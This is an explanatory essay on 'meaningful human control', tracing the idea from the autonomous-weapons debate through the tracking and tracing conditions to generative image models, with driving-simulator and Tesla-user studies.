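# Meaningful Human Control of Generative Deep Learning Systems

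## Where the phrase comes from and what a generative model lets a person decide

Meaningful human control means that a person has enough control over an outcome, by some stated standard, for it to count as their doing. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 as a demand about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once switched on. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to driverless cars and medicine. Artists and computer scientists apply it to generative models, which are neural networks trained on data to produce new images, sound, text, code or actions resembling that data. In all these fields, the word "meaningful" excludes cases where a person is present, and may even press the button, but the machine decides everything that matters. It is much less clear how much control is enough, and a standard developed for weapons may not suit people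 making images.

### The demand about weapons

The phrase first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), published by Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. Article 36 was responding to the British government. A minister had told parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry considered this legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. The government could hold both positions because nobody had defined human control. Some person always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a machine that then picks its own targets, and Article 36 thought that plainly insufficient.

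Article 36's own proposal had three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system suggested the object, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in the area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may strike several objects, but if a machine goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, control is no longer meaningful. Article 36 based the proposal on its view of the law, including the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive, and Article 36 argued that applying the rule requires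 a moral judgment. It also argued that the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply.

Horowitz and Scharre asked what the phrase adds to the existing laws of war. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, they found two camps. One treats meaningful human control as a design principle that helps soldiers obey the existing rules, and the other treats it as an additional rule, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing law would still be illegal without it. They took no side, but they named concerns that any version has to address. One is an accountability gap, in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is responsible because nobody chose that target. Their example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war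 and killed the pilots. They also wanted people to keep moral responsibility for killing, and weapons to stay safe when they malfunction, since a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

In the primer's best-known example, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has almost no control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also acts on what sensors and computers report, perhaps within seconds, and a computer then guides the missile. Yet the pilot is in control, because the pilot knows something about the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. The physical action is much the same in both cases, but the pilot understands more about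 what it will do. Control also does not require a person to approve every target. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles too fast for a person to approve each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the systems on, monitoring them and switching them off.

Horowitz and Scharre drew their own standard from such cases. It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers have done what effective control of the weapon requires. They deliberately asked only for "enough" information. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, had asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of aborting an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre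 replied that nobody has had full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock cannot be recalled once thrown. A standard that nearly every weapon in history fails does little to identify what is new about autonomous ones. This objection is strong, but it also treats a good deal of present military practice as acceptable by definition.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, reduced the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control. Article 36 (2015) had already said that control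 must be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Roff and Moyes added a fuller list of what strengthens control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. They also argued that designers exercise control before a war, commanders during an attack, and courts and superiors afterwards. In their view, general orders from high command cannot replace control over the attack itself, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They conceded that it is an open question how large an "attack" may grow before it becomes several.

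None of these texts defines the threshold exactly, and that vagueness was useful for diplomacy. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that treaties already forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. The phrase gave governments a common language that required little technical knowledge. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) adds that it let states avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" is and, unlike a ban, left room for some autonomous functions. Roff and Moyes said openly that "meaningful" mainly marks work still to be done. But Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would become an "empty platitude" that would seem to resolve the matter, and UNIDIR noticed that speakers had begun to leave out what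 was to be controlled, so that one meant a weapon system and another meant each attack. Philosophers later offered two conditions, tracking and tracing, as the missing theory, but disagreement persists. Wood (2026) objects that some versions are effectively bans because they require a human to be able to intervene at every moment, and argues that limits set before launch can provide enough control.

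The United States used different wording in a 2012 Defense Department directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR called judgment the more passive word. A person can exercise judgment once, when approving a design or a mission, and have no influence over what follows, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence. The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gradually moved towards combining the two terms. The December 2025 draft by the group of government experts (CCW GGE on LAWS), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to find the original phrase, "meaningful human control", too political.

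On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus, now with the words "control and human judgment". Their chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week. The Austrian delegate complained there that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. States also still interpreted the agreed words differently. The Russian delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and in another United Nations transcript the Turkish delegate stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

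The conference that received this report ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the CCW works by consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can block an agreement. The delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Around 100 countries had wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story. The older phrase is still used outside the drafts. It appears in the headline of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued three days before the conference ended without a vote.

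### From request to picture

A generative model is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. To train a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, developers add random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and adjust the weights until the model can accurately predict the added noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Many such programs work on a compressed list of numbers and decode it into pixels at the end. Language models usually generate text one word fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the text so far, and the program draws one, appends it, and repeats the process.

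For images the whole process fits into one line:

x = G(z, c, θ)

Here x is the finished picture, θ is the model's weights, c is the conditions the user supplies, such as the prompt (the text that asks for the picture), and z is the latent vector, the list of numbers from which the model makes the picture. A seed, a single number, fixes the random choice of z. With the same software and settings, the same θ, c and z give the same picture. A person can therefore act on the weights, through training data and fine-tuning; on the conditions, through the prompt and a reference image or sketch; or on the latent vector, directly or through the seed. A person can also edit finished pictures and choose among them.

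A bookseller might want a picture for her shop window of a heron standing in a flooded street at dawn, in ink and watercolour. Long before she types anything, other people have chosen the pictures in the training data and their captions. If most of the herons there were captioned "bird", the model may well produce something closer to a stork. Her only control over this is her choice of model. She may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small collection of pictures. With twenty scans of her own ink drawings, she can shift the weights towards her line and colours, and this will affect every later picture, whether or not it shows a heron.

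Her prompt specifies a bird, a place, an hour and a medium, but not which way the heron faces, how deep the water is or whether the houses look Dutch or Japanese. The noise and patterns in the training data determine those details. A new seed changes the noise. With one seed the heron stands on the left under a street lamp, and with the next it is a grey speck at the end of the road. She cannot predict from the number 8 what picture it will produce, so a seed helps her return to a picture she has seen but not aim for a new one. If she keeps the seed and changes "dawn" to "dusk", the layout often stays the same, though this is not guaranteed.

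Most products hide the latent vector. Where the software exposes it, she can mix the vectors of two pictures,

z = (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂,

and move from the first picture towards the second as t rises from 0 to 1. (Programs for diffusion models often follow a curve between the two, because a plain average of two noise patterns is too weak.) In some models she can also add a direction that changes mainly one property, say the size of the bird.

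A sketch conveys layout better than words do. Five pencil lines can show where a heron stands and how high the horizon is. Some programs give the model the sketch as an additional input alongside the prompt. Others add noise to the sketch and generate the image from that instead of from pure noise, with a setting for how much of the sketch is kept.

Suppose the result is right except for the street lamp. She can mark that area and have the program generate it again, type an instruction to remove the lamp, or paint over it by hand. Painting gives her the most exact control, but it is no longer generation. Finally, she selects a picture. If she made 64 and hangs one, her choice largely determines what passers-by see but has no effect on how the 64 were made. In information theory, choosing one of 64 is equivalent to making six yes-or-no decisions, regardless of how long she spends looking at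 them.

### A forbidden outcome and an open one

Roff and Moyes describe technology as a tool for translating a user's intent into outcomes in a particular context. This description fits both the commander and the bookseller, but their intents differ in kind. In the weapons debate, everyone can name an outcome to prevent, the unlawful killing of civilians, and can ask whether the operator knew enough and could act soon enough to prevent it. The bookseller's intent may go no further than a heron, water and early light. If the heron has its back to the viewer, nothing has gone wrong, and she may prefer the image to what she had imagined. If an image fails, she loses a minute and tries another seed, so being able to intervene in time matters little to her, though it matters a great deal with a missile.

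The comparison with weapons is closer for dangerous generated pictures, such as a forged photograph of a real person. For the heron, the idea of a person who is informed and acts deliberately still applies, but the weapons debate doesn't settle how much information that person needs. Horowitz and Scharre could define enough information as enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, because attacks are subject to the law of war. There is no comparable rule for what a heron in a flooded street has to look like.

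## Tracking and tracing, the two conditions of the philosophical account

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophy of moral responsibility to develop a standard of control for self-driving cars and other civilian machines as well as weapons. It proposes two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition depends on a particular law or on who operates which controls, so we can ask whether a generated picture could meet them.

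### From one mind to a system of people and machines

The argument starts from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes in genes, brains and circumstances. Some philosophers reject this and tie responsibility to a special human power independent of such causes. If they are right, responsibility may be lost as soon as a person hands a decision to a machine, which has no such power. Compatibilists judge responsibility by the kind of process that led to the action, and part of that process could take place in a machine.

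Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their description of the right process from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it, which requires the mechanism behind the action to be moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to leave the house because of her phobia. Fischer and Ravizza consider other circumstances only to establish how the actual mechanism is disposed to work, so it does not matter whether the person could have brought them about.

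The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions have effects and that others may react morally to them because of those effects. A brainwashed man doesn't meet this condition because, although he may respond to reasons very well, they are somebody else's reasons. By contrast, someone who knowingly lets a coin settle an important question has chosen a random method and is responsible for the result.

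Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a mechanism inside one person's head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a mind can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reason that a machine through which people act can likewise be part of the mechanism that produces their actions. Guidance control then applies to the operators, software, interfaces and surrounding institutions taken together. This extension is the most contestable step in the argument. In the original theory, one person has the reasons, the mechanism and the responsibility. In the extended version, a programmer may supply some of the reasons and a user others, while a third person takes the blame. It is not obvious that such a network guides an action as a mind does.

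### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play while the viewer was making coffee, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two men. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. Nozick explains why with four conditions for a person S to know a proposition P:

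1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third, because he would have believed in Federer's victory even if Federer had lost.

A system under meaningful human control must track both the facts and the relevant human moral reasons. Suppose an officer uses it to find out whether there are children at a target. It must report children if they are there and must not report them if they aren't. It must also respond to the officer's moral reasons. If the people at the target were young men carrying explosives, her reasons would be different, and the system's behaviour should differ accordingly. The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery lie between the person and the effect. Probabilistic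 systems can qualify, though someone has to decide how reliable they must be for the purpose.

Good results alone do not show that a system tracks reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that had sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error before it was found to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) adds the example of a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A system can therefore fail at tracking by ignoring a reason or by reacting to something that is not a reason.

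### The tracing condition

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. They follow responsibility back from the act to an earlier moment when the person was able to choose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. At least one of the people who design, program, deploy or operate the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects.

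The condition is not satisfied if this understanding is split between two people, even if both act in good faith. Programmers may know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore give users a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have inspected the cockpit but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if he could no longer prevent it by then. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The aim is to have someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

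### Why operating the machine is not the point

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system directly. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses the crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 to show that direct operation does little to guarantee meaningful human control. The sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel, was killed. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, because it responded to the pedals and the wheel just as an old car would. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive alive. It could have slowed down and pulled over when he failed to react to the warnings, but nobody had designed it to do so.

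To describe the difference, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the act, such as the intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more complex and further from the act, such as the plan to drive home, the wish to be rested for work, and the norms and laws of a society. Only the relative order matters, so someone on Earth who steers a rover on Mars still acts on a proximal reason, even though the rover turns about 14 minutes later. A taxi passenger controls the destination and perhaps nothing else. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control, because a car can serve distal reasons that its driver is failing to serve.

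People can also control a system without operating it directly. For example, a road authority can keep automated cars under control by giving them their own lanes, where they never meet the cyclists they cannot handle. But a system under control can still produce a bad outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what it will do, so both conditions hold and she is guilty of a deliberate crime.

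### A picture for a children's hospital

A children's hospital has commissioned an illustrator to make a picture for the room where children wait before an operation. The picture should calm them. She asks an image model for a watercolour of a fox with a bandaged paw, sitting up in bed.

She can test whether the picture responds to her instruction by keeping the seed and changing one word. If she replaces "fox" with "badger" and a badger appears in the bed, the picture has responded to a proximal reason. If she only adds a comma and the bed moves to the other side of the room, that counts against tracking, because the comma gave no reason for the change. A new picture is good evidence of tracking only if it differs in the way that the changed reason calls for.

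The purpose is harder to test. Suppose a veterinary college had made the same request to teach students how to dress a wound. The illustrator would then have reason to want the injury visible and the bandage correct. But the same words and seed would give her the same gentle fox. The purpose does not appear in the formula x = G(z, c, θ), so it can affect the picture only by changing something that does. The fox looks gentle because most watercolour foxes in the training data do. The picture therefore suits the hospital by luck, much as the viewer was right about Federer by luck.

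She could add the purpose to the prompt. The words "for children waiting for surgery" may well produce a softer picture, but they may also add a surgeon to it, because a model trained on captions can treat any noun in a prompt as something to draw. Some products first pass the request through a language model, which might ask what the picture is for and rewrite the prompt to suit. The purpose can then influence the picture, but whether it has the right effect would have to be tested.

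Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole system, which includes the illustrator as well as the model. Working for the veterinary college, she would reject the gentle fox and try again until the image showed a usable wound. The illustrator and model together would then track the purpose, although the model alone does not. This depends entirely on what she would have rejected. If she would have sent the first fox to either client, she plays no greater part than a person who presses a button when a bulb lights up.

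Tracing is in one respect easier than with weapons, because the illustrator sees the picture before any child does, whereas a commander cannot inspect an explosion in advance. She can judge the likely effect on a frightened six-year-old without knowing anything about diffusion. But she may not see that the fox is a near copy of another artist's, and a nurse might notice what she misses, such as a drip attached in a way that would alarm a child who has had one. The developer may know how often the model copies its training pictures but has never heard of this hospital. If the illustrator also wrongly assumes that the model never copies, nobody has both halves of the understanding needed to foresee that risk, as with the programmers and the commanders.

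### Whose reasons count

Under the 2018 definition, the reasons must be human, but they need not be the user's. This is sensible for cars, which should obey traffic law whatever the passenger prefers. But if the developer has trained the image model never to show a wound, the illustrator cannot make the veterinary picture, and the system tracks the developer's reasons over hers. The system may still be under meaningful human control, but the illustrator does not have that control.

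Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the tracking condition and disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio likewise leave the choice to public debate, but they illustrate one possible answer with a car that follows two rules. It responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the remaining reasons it responds to the most proximal. Lucy, who distrusts the autopilot, drives home manually through fog. Her car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves, because she also wants to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than any of his plans.

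These rules would be heavy-handed for the hospital picture. If the illustrator asked for an enormous syringe, a system that followed them would leave it out because syringes frighten children. But she may have wanted one as tall as the fox because it is absurd, and laughing can help children feel less afraid. The rules work only if the system recognises real conflicts between reasons, which is much harder with a joke than with a wreck on the road. They also assume that the purpose is fixed, although an artist may revise it when she sees a result. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow for other rules that give the user's proximal reasons priority, and these seem the better default for expression. To establish authorship, we also have to name the person whose reasons the system tracks.

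### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, found the two conditions too abstract to build from. They derived four properties that development teams can work on and illustrated them with automated cars and software that scores job interviews. Researchers have since tried to measure some of what the conditions require in practice.

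The most developed property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to also specify where a system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. The developer and the hospital might agree that the image model may make pictures for the walls but not for the leaflet that shows children how to use an inhaler, where a wrong detail could hurt someone.

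The people and the AI must also have appropriate and mutually compatible representations. If "gentle" means unhurried to the illustrator, but the model has learned to associate the word with pastel colours and large eyes, its pictures will keep failing to match her request. A person's responsibility should also match their ability and authority to control the system. It would be unfair to blame the illustrator alone for a syringe if the product had rewritten her prompt without showing her the new version. Finally, explicit links should connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A signed approval of the final picture would be one such link, if the person signing had really looked at it.

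These properties improve on the tracking and tracing conditions alone because a team can check whether it has written down a domain or shown the user the rewritten prompt. But they do not determine which reasons belong in the domain, and two recent objections concern this question.

### Beliefs, facts and the person who is responsible

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the account is ambiguous about what a reason is. A motivating reason is a mental state. For example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If it is not going to rain, Alida has the motivating reason without the normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theories of responsibility behind the account are about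 normative reasons. A drug addict, for instance, acts on powerful motivating reasons, but we say she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop.

If Veluwenkamp is right about this, the account also has trouble assigning responsibility. Its defenders use tracking to help determine who is responsible when a system causes harm, because they take the people whose reasons the system tracks to be the ones in control. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every normative reason is agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same position. On such a theory, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, and tracking cannot identify either of them as the one in control.

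The hospital picture shows how much this matters for creative work. The illustrator has a reason to make the picture because it would calm frightened children, but so do the nurse, the developer and anyone else who could make it. A picture made in response to this reason might be excellent, but that would not make it the illustrator's.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways to resolve this problem. Defenders can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They can say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of a particular mind, but then the theories of responsibility they started from no longer support their account. Or they can assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking, which he finds most plausible. His choice seems right for weapons and cars, since the car should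 respond to the lorry even if the driver falsely believes that the road is clear. It seems less suitable for expression. Suppose the illustrator believes that deep blue is calming, but the evidence favours green. A model that quietly changed her blue to green would respond better to the facts but would disregard her reasons for choosing blue.

Kozlovski (2025) raises a similar doubt about cars in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A rule that systems should follow only normative reasons would take this decision away from him.

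### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the matter, and it usually doesn't. A system may therefore identify every relevant reason, weigh them correctly, and still have no basis for choosing. Restricting the system to normative reasons does not help, since these are often the ones that fail to settle the choice. A moral domain excludes some options but may leave several to choose from. Kozlovski finds that the scale of proximal and distal reasons does not solve the problem either.

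A picture involves many choices of this kind. An illustrator who wants to calm a child could use a fox or a hedgehog, a striped or plain blanket, and morning or evening light. If she doesn't specify these details, random noise and patterns in the training data determine them. That would be alarming in a weapon, but it is normal in a picture, since even watercolour painters leave some details to how the water runs.

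Kozlovski discusses two ways people handle such choices. One is to make the standard more precise by an arbitrary decision, for instance that "calming" will mean fewer bright colours. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it. The musician who commits to the clarinet becomes someone for whom it matters more. If the illustrator decides that this will be a hedgehog picture, she gains a reason to turn down good foxes. If the noise produces the hedgehog instead, no one has yet committed to it, though she might still do so on seeing it.

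In the coin toss example, an illustrator who knowingly leaves the blanket to chance is responsible for it by Fischer and Ravizza's standard. But Kozlovski separates three senses of responsibility. A person is accountable if blame or praise would be appropriate, and answerable if they can explain the decision. An action is attributable to a person if it reflects who they are and what they value. The illustrator can be accountable for the random stripes because she approved them, even if they reflect nothing about her. The weapons debate was mostly about accountability. Someone who asks whether a picture is really the illustrator's work is usually asking about attributability, which the tracing condition does not require.

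### Does a machine have to respond to reasons at all?

Wood accepts that people should control autonomous systems but rejects tracking as a test of whether they do. His example is an office thermostat that learns to keep him comfortable. On a day when he wears a thick sweater, it lowers the temperature, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood had a moral reason to keep the room warm, and the thermostat did not respond to it. He insists that he still controlled the thermostat, even if his only chance to change the setting was early that morning, and that he just forgot about his colleague. He argues that machines carry out processes and do not make decisions, so it is a mistake to expect them to respond to moral reasons.

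Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already answered a related worry by pointing out that tracking applies to the whole system, whose human members can do much of the responding. On this reading, Wood and his thermostat would satisfy the condition as long as he would have remembered his colleague on most other days. The reply works, but it makes tracking much easier to satisfy, since almost any tool in the hands of an attentive person will pass. Applying the condition then reveals more about the person than about the machine, as it did with the hospital picture.

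Wood's test is whether a system extends the user's will or takes its place. He notes that a soldier who throws a grenade does not control where each fragment goes, but controls the grenade if he knows how it works and uses it for his own end. An illustrator who has decided on a fox and knows roughly what the model will do with the word is in a similar position. By contrast, Wood worries about software that recommends military targets, even though a human makes the final choice. People tend to defer to a recommendation, especially when they see it before they have thought for themselves. An illustrator who asks a chatbot what sick children like to look at, and takes its first suggestion, may offload her will in the same way, even if she approves every step. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, describes a similar influence in tools generally, since having a hammer inclines us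 to hammer things. Tracking and tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define them, do not directly test where a person's reasons came from. The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own could be extended to do so, since it was originally meant to exclude manipulation.

Wood's comparison with the grenade has a limit. He says that a person can control a tool without controlling its outcomes, which may be enough for a soldier as long as the harm stays within lawful bounds. But an illustrator usually cares about the particular picture, and control of the tool is little use to her if it never produces the fox she wants.

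Critics also complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no single meaning. Kozlovski cites Robbins and Davidovic, among others, for the view that it remains vague and contested in law. Abbink and colleagues do not settle on one notion in their handbook on the subject. They include control for safety, responsibility and other values, and they distinguish the control that individuals have from the control that a society has over its technology. These kinds of control can conflict. For example, a self-driving car that overrules a drunk driver is safer because he has less control. Defenders of tracking and tracing can reply that their conditions are deliberately general and that people must fill in the relevant reasons for each use. That reply is fair only if they also say what the control is for in each case. The hospital wants to be sure that the picture will not frighten anyone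 and that somebody will answer for it if it does, while the illustrator wants it to be her picture. A strict filter and a signed approval might meet all the hospital's needs but still produce a fox that she would never have drawn.

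## How the two conditions have been measured in driving, rescue robotics and medicine

Tracking and tracing are easier to test on a car than on a picture, because a driver clearly wants to arrive without hitting anyone. Much of the work on measuring the two conditions therefore concerns driving. Most of it comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Several of the researchers who proposed the four properties for designers work there, so supporters of the theory have done most of the testing.

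### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based directly on the four properties. Twenty-four licensed drivers each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that let the automation push against their hands. They had no pedals, and the car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour along 1.4 kilometres of two-way country road. To overtake slower traffic, they repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane while other vehicles came towards them. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him. Engineers call this a silent failure. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might make mistakes and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely, but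 the location of the failure varied between runs.

The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the motor turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver continuously feels and corrects what the automation is doing. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque (turning force) to the wheel, and gradually took over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Everyone drove one run by hand and then four in each mode, in random order.

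After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three stood for compatible representations: that the car understood the driver's intentions, that the driver understood the car's behaviour, and that the two were working towards the same goal. A statement about having sufficient control stood for the match between responsibility and the ability and authority to control. A statement about feeling responsible stood for the link between the machine's actions and a person aware of their responsibility. The last two, on how safe the drivers felt and how far they trusted the car, belong to none of the four properties but can influence how people judge their control. No statement covered the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes.

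George and colleagues also recorded what the drivers did, and they predicted in advance how 15 pairs of a rating and a measurement would be related. One measurement was the conflict in steering torque,

conflict = −(driver's torque × motor's torque),

which they counted only above the threshold of 0.2 newton metres. If both twist the wheel the same way, the product is positive and there is no conflict. If they twist it in opposite directions, the conflict grows with the force that each applies.

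Only one of the 15 predictions held. The more conflict there was in a run, the less the drivers felt that the car had understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). This result is fairly secure, since it would survive a strict correction for 15 tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. Consistent with this, some drivers complained in written comments of strong resistance when they tried to steer their own way.

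The car, however, followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, with fixed settings, and never adapted to the driver. The rating therefore cannot measure tracking, because it varied while the car's responsiveness to the driver's reasons stayed the same. George and colleagues also conclude that careful tuning of the steering can make people feel understood by a system that does not adapt to them. A manufacturer could raise the score by using a gentler motor, even if the car still headed for the motorcyclist.

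Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later to the silent failure gave higher ratings for sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They doubt that overconfidence slowed drivers' reactions, because drivers felt more in control under shared control yet reacted faster in that mode. But this is a comparison between modes, and overconfidence could still explain differences within each mode. With 15 tests, a result of this size could also be due to chance.

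The data did not support the other 13 predictions. Drivers who took over more often, or strayed further from the car's planned path, did not reliably feel more responsible. No measurement was reliably related to drivers' feeling that they understood the car or were working with it. George and colleagues suspect that such feelings depend on single moments, which averaging over a whole run hides.

Shared control looked better than traded control in several respects. Drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used a lower peak force, kept a longer time to collision and took over more often. They also gave higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust, but not for feeling understood by the car. The rating differences are tentative because the researchers had not predicted them and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The number of takeovers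 is also hard to interpret, because a takeover under traded control meant that the driver had switched the automation off, while under shared control it meant only that the driver and the automation had begun to push against each other. Conflict, steering reversals, smoothness and distance from the planned path did not differ reliably between the modes.

Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, though this may only mean that they had listened to the instructions. George and colleagues find it troubling that people so readily accept responsibility for a system whose limitations may prevent them from fulfilling that responsibility. In the written comments, one driver felt less responsible when the wheel forced a movement on them, and another when their hands had nothing to do.

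All the participants were between 23 and 36 years old, and most were students or academics. They may have taken more risks in the simulator than they would on a road, because a crash could not hurt anyone. The sample of 24 was also too small to rule out weaker relations that the researchers did not detect. They offer the results as preliminary evidence for their method and warn that people can feel in control when they are not.

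### Tesla owners on real roads

Interviews can reach people who have used automation for months. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer, brake and accelerate but require constant supervision. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and the researchers analysed 99 of them, excluding four in German. The interviewers had not introduced the idea of meaningful human control, so the researchers used a program to search the transcripts for passages about four safety features, for example places where "emergency" occurred near "braking". They then classified each passage by hand.

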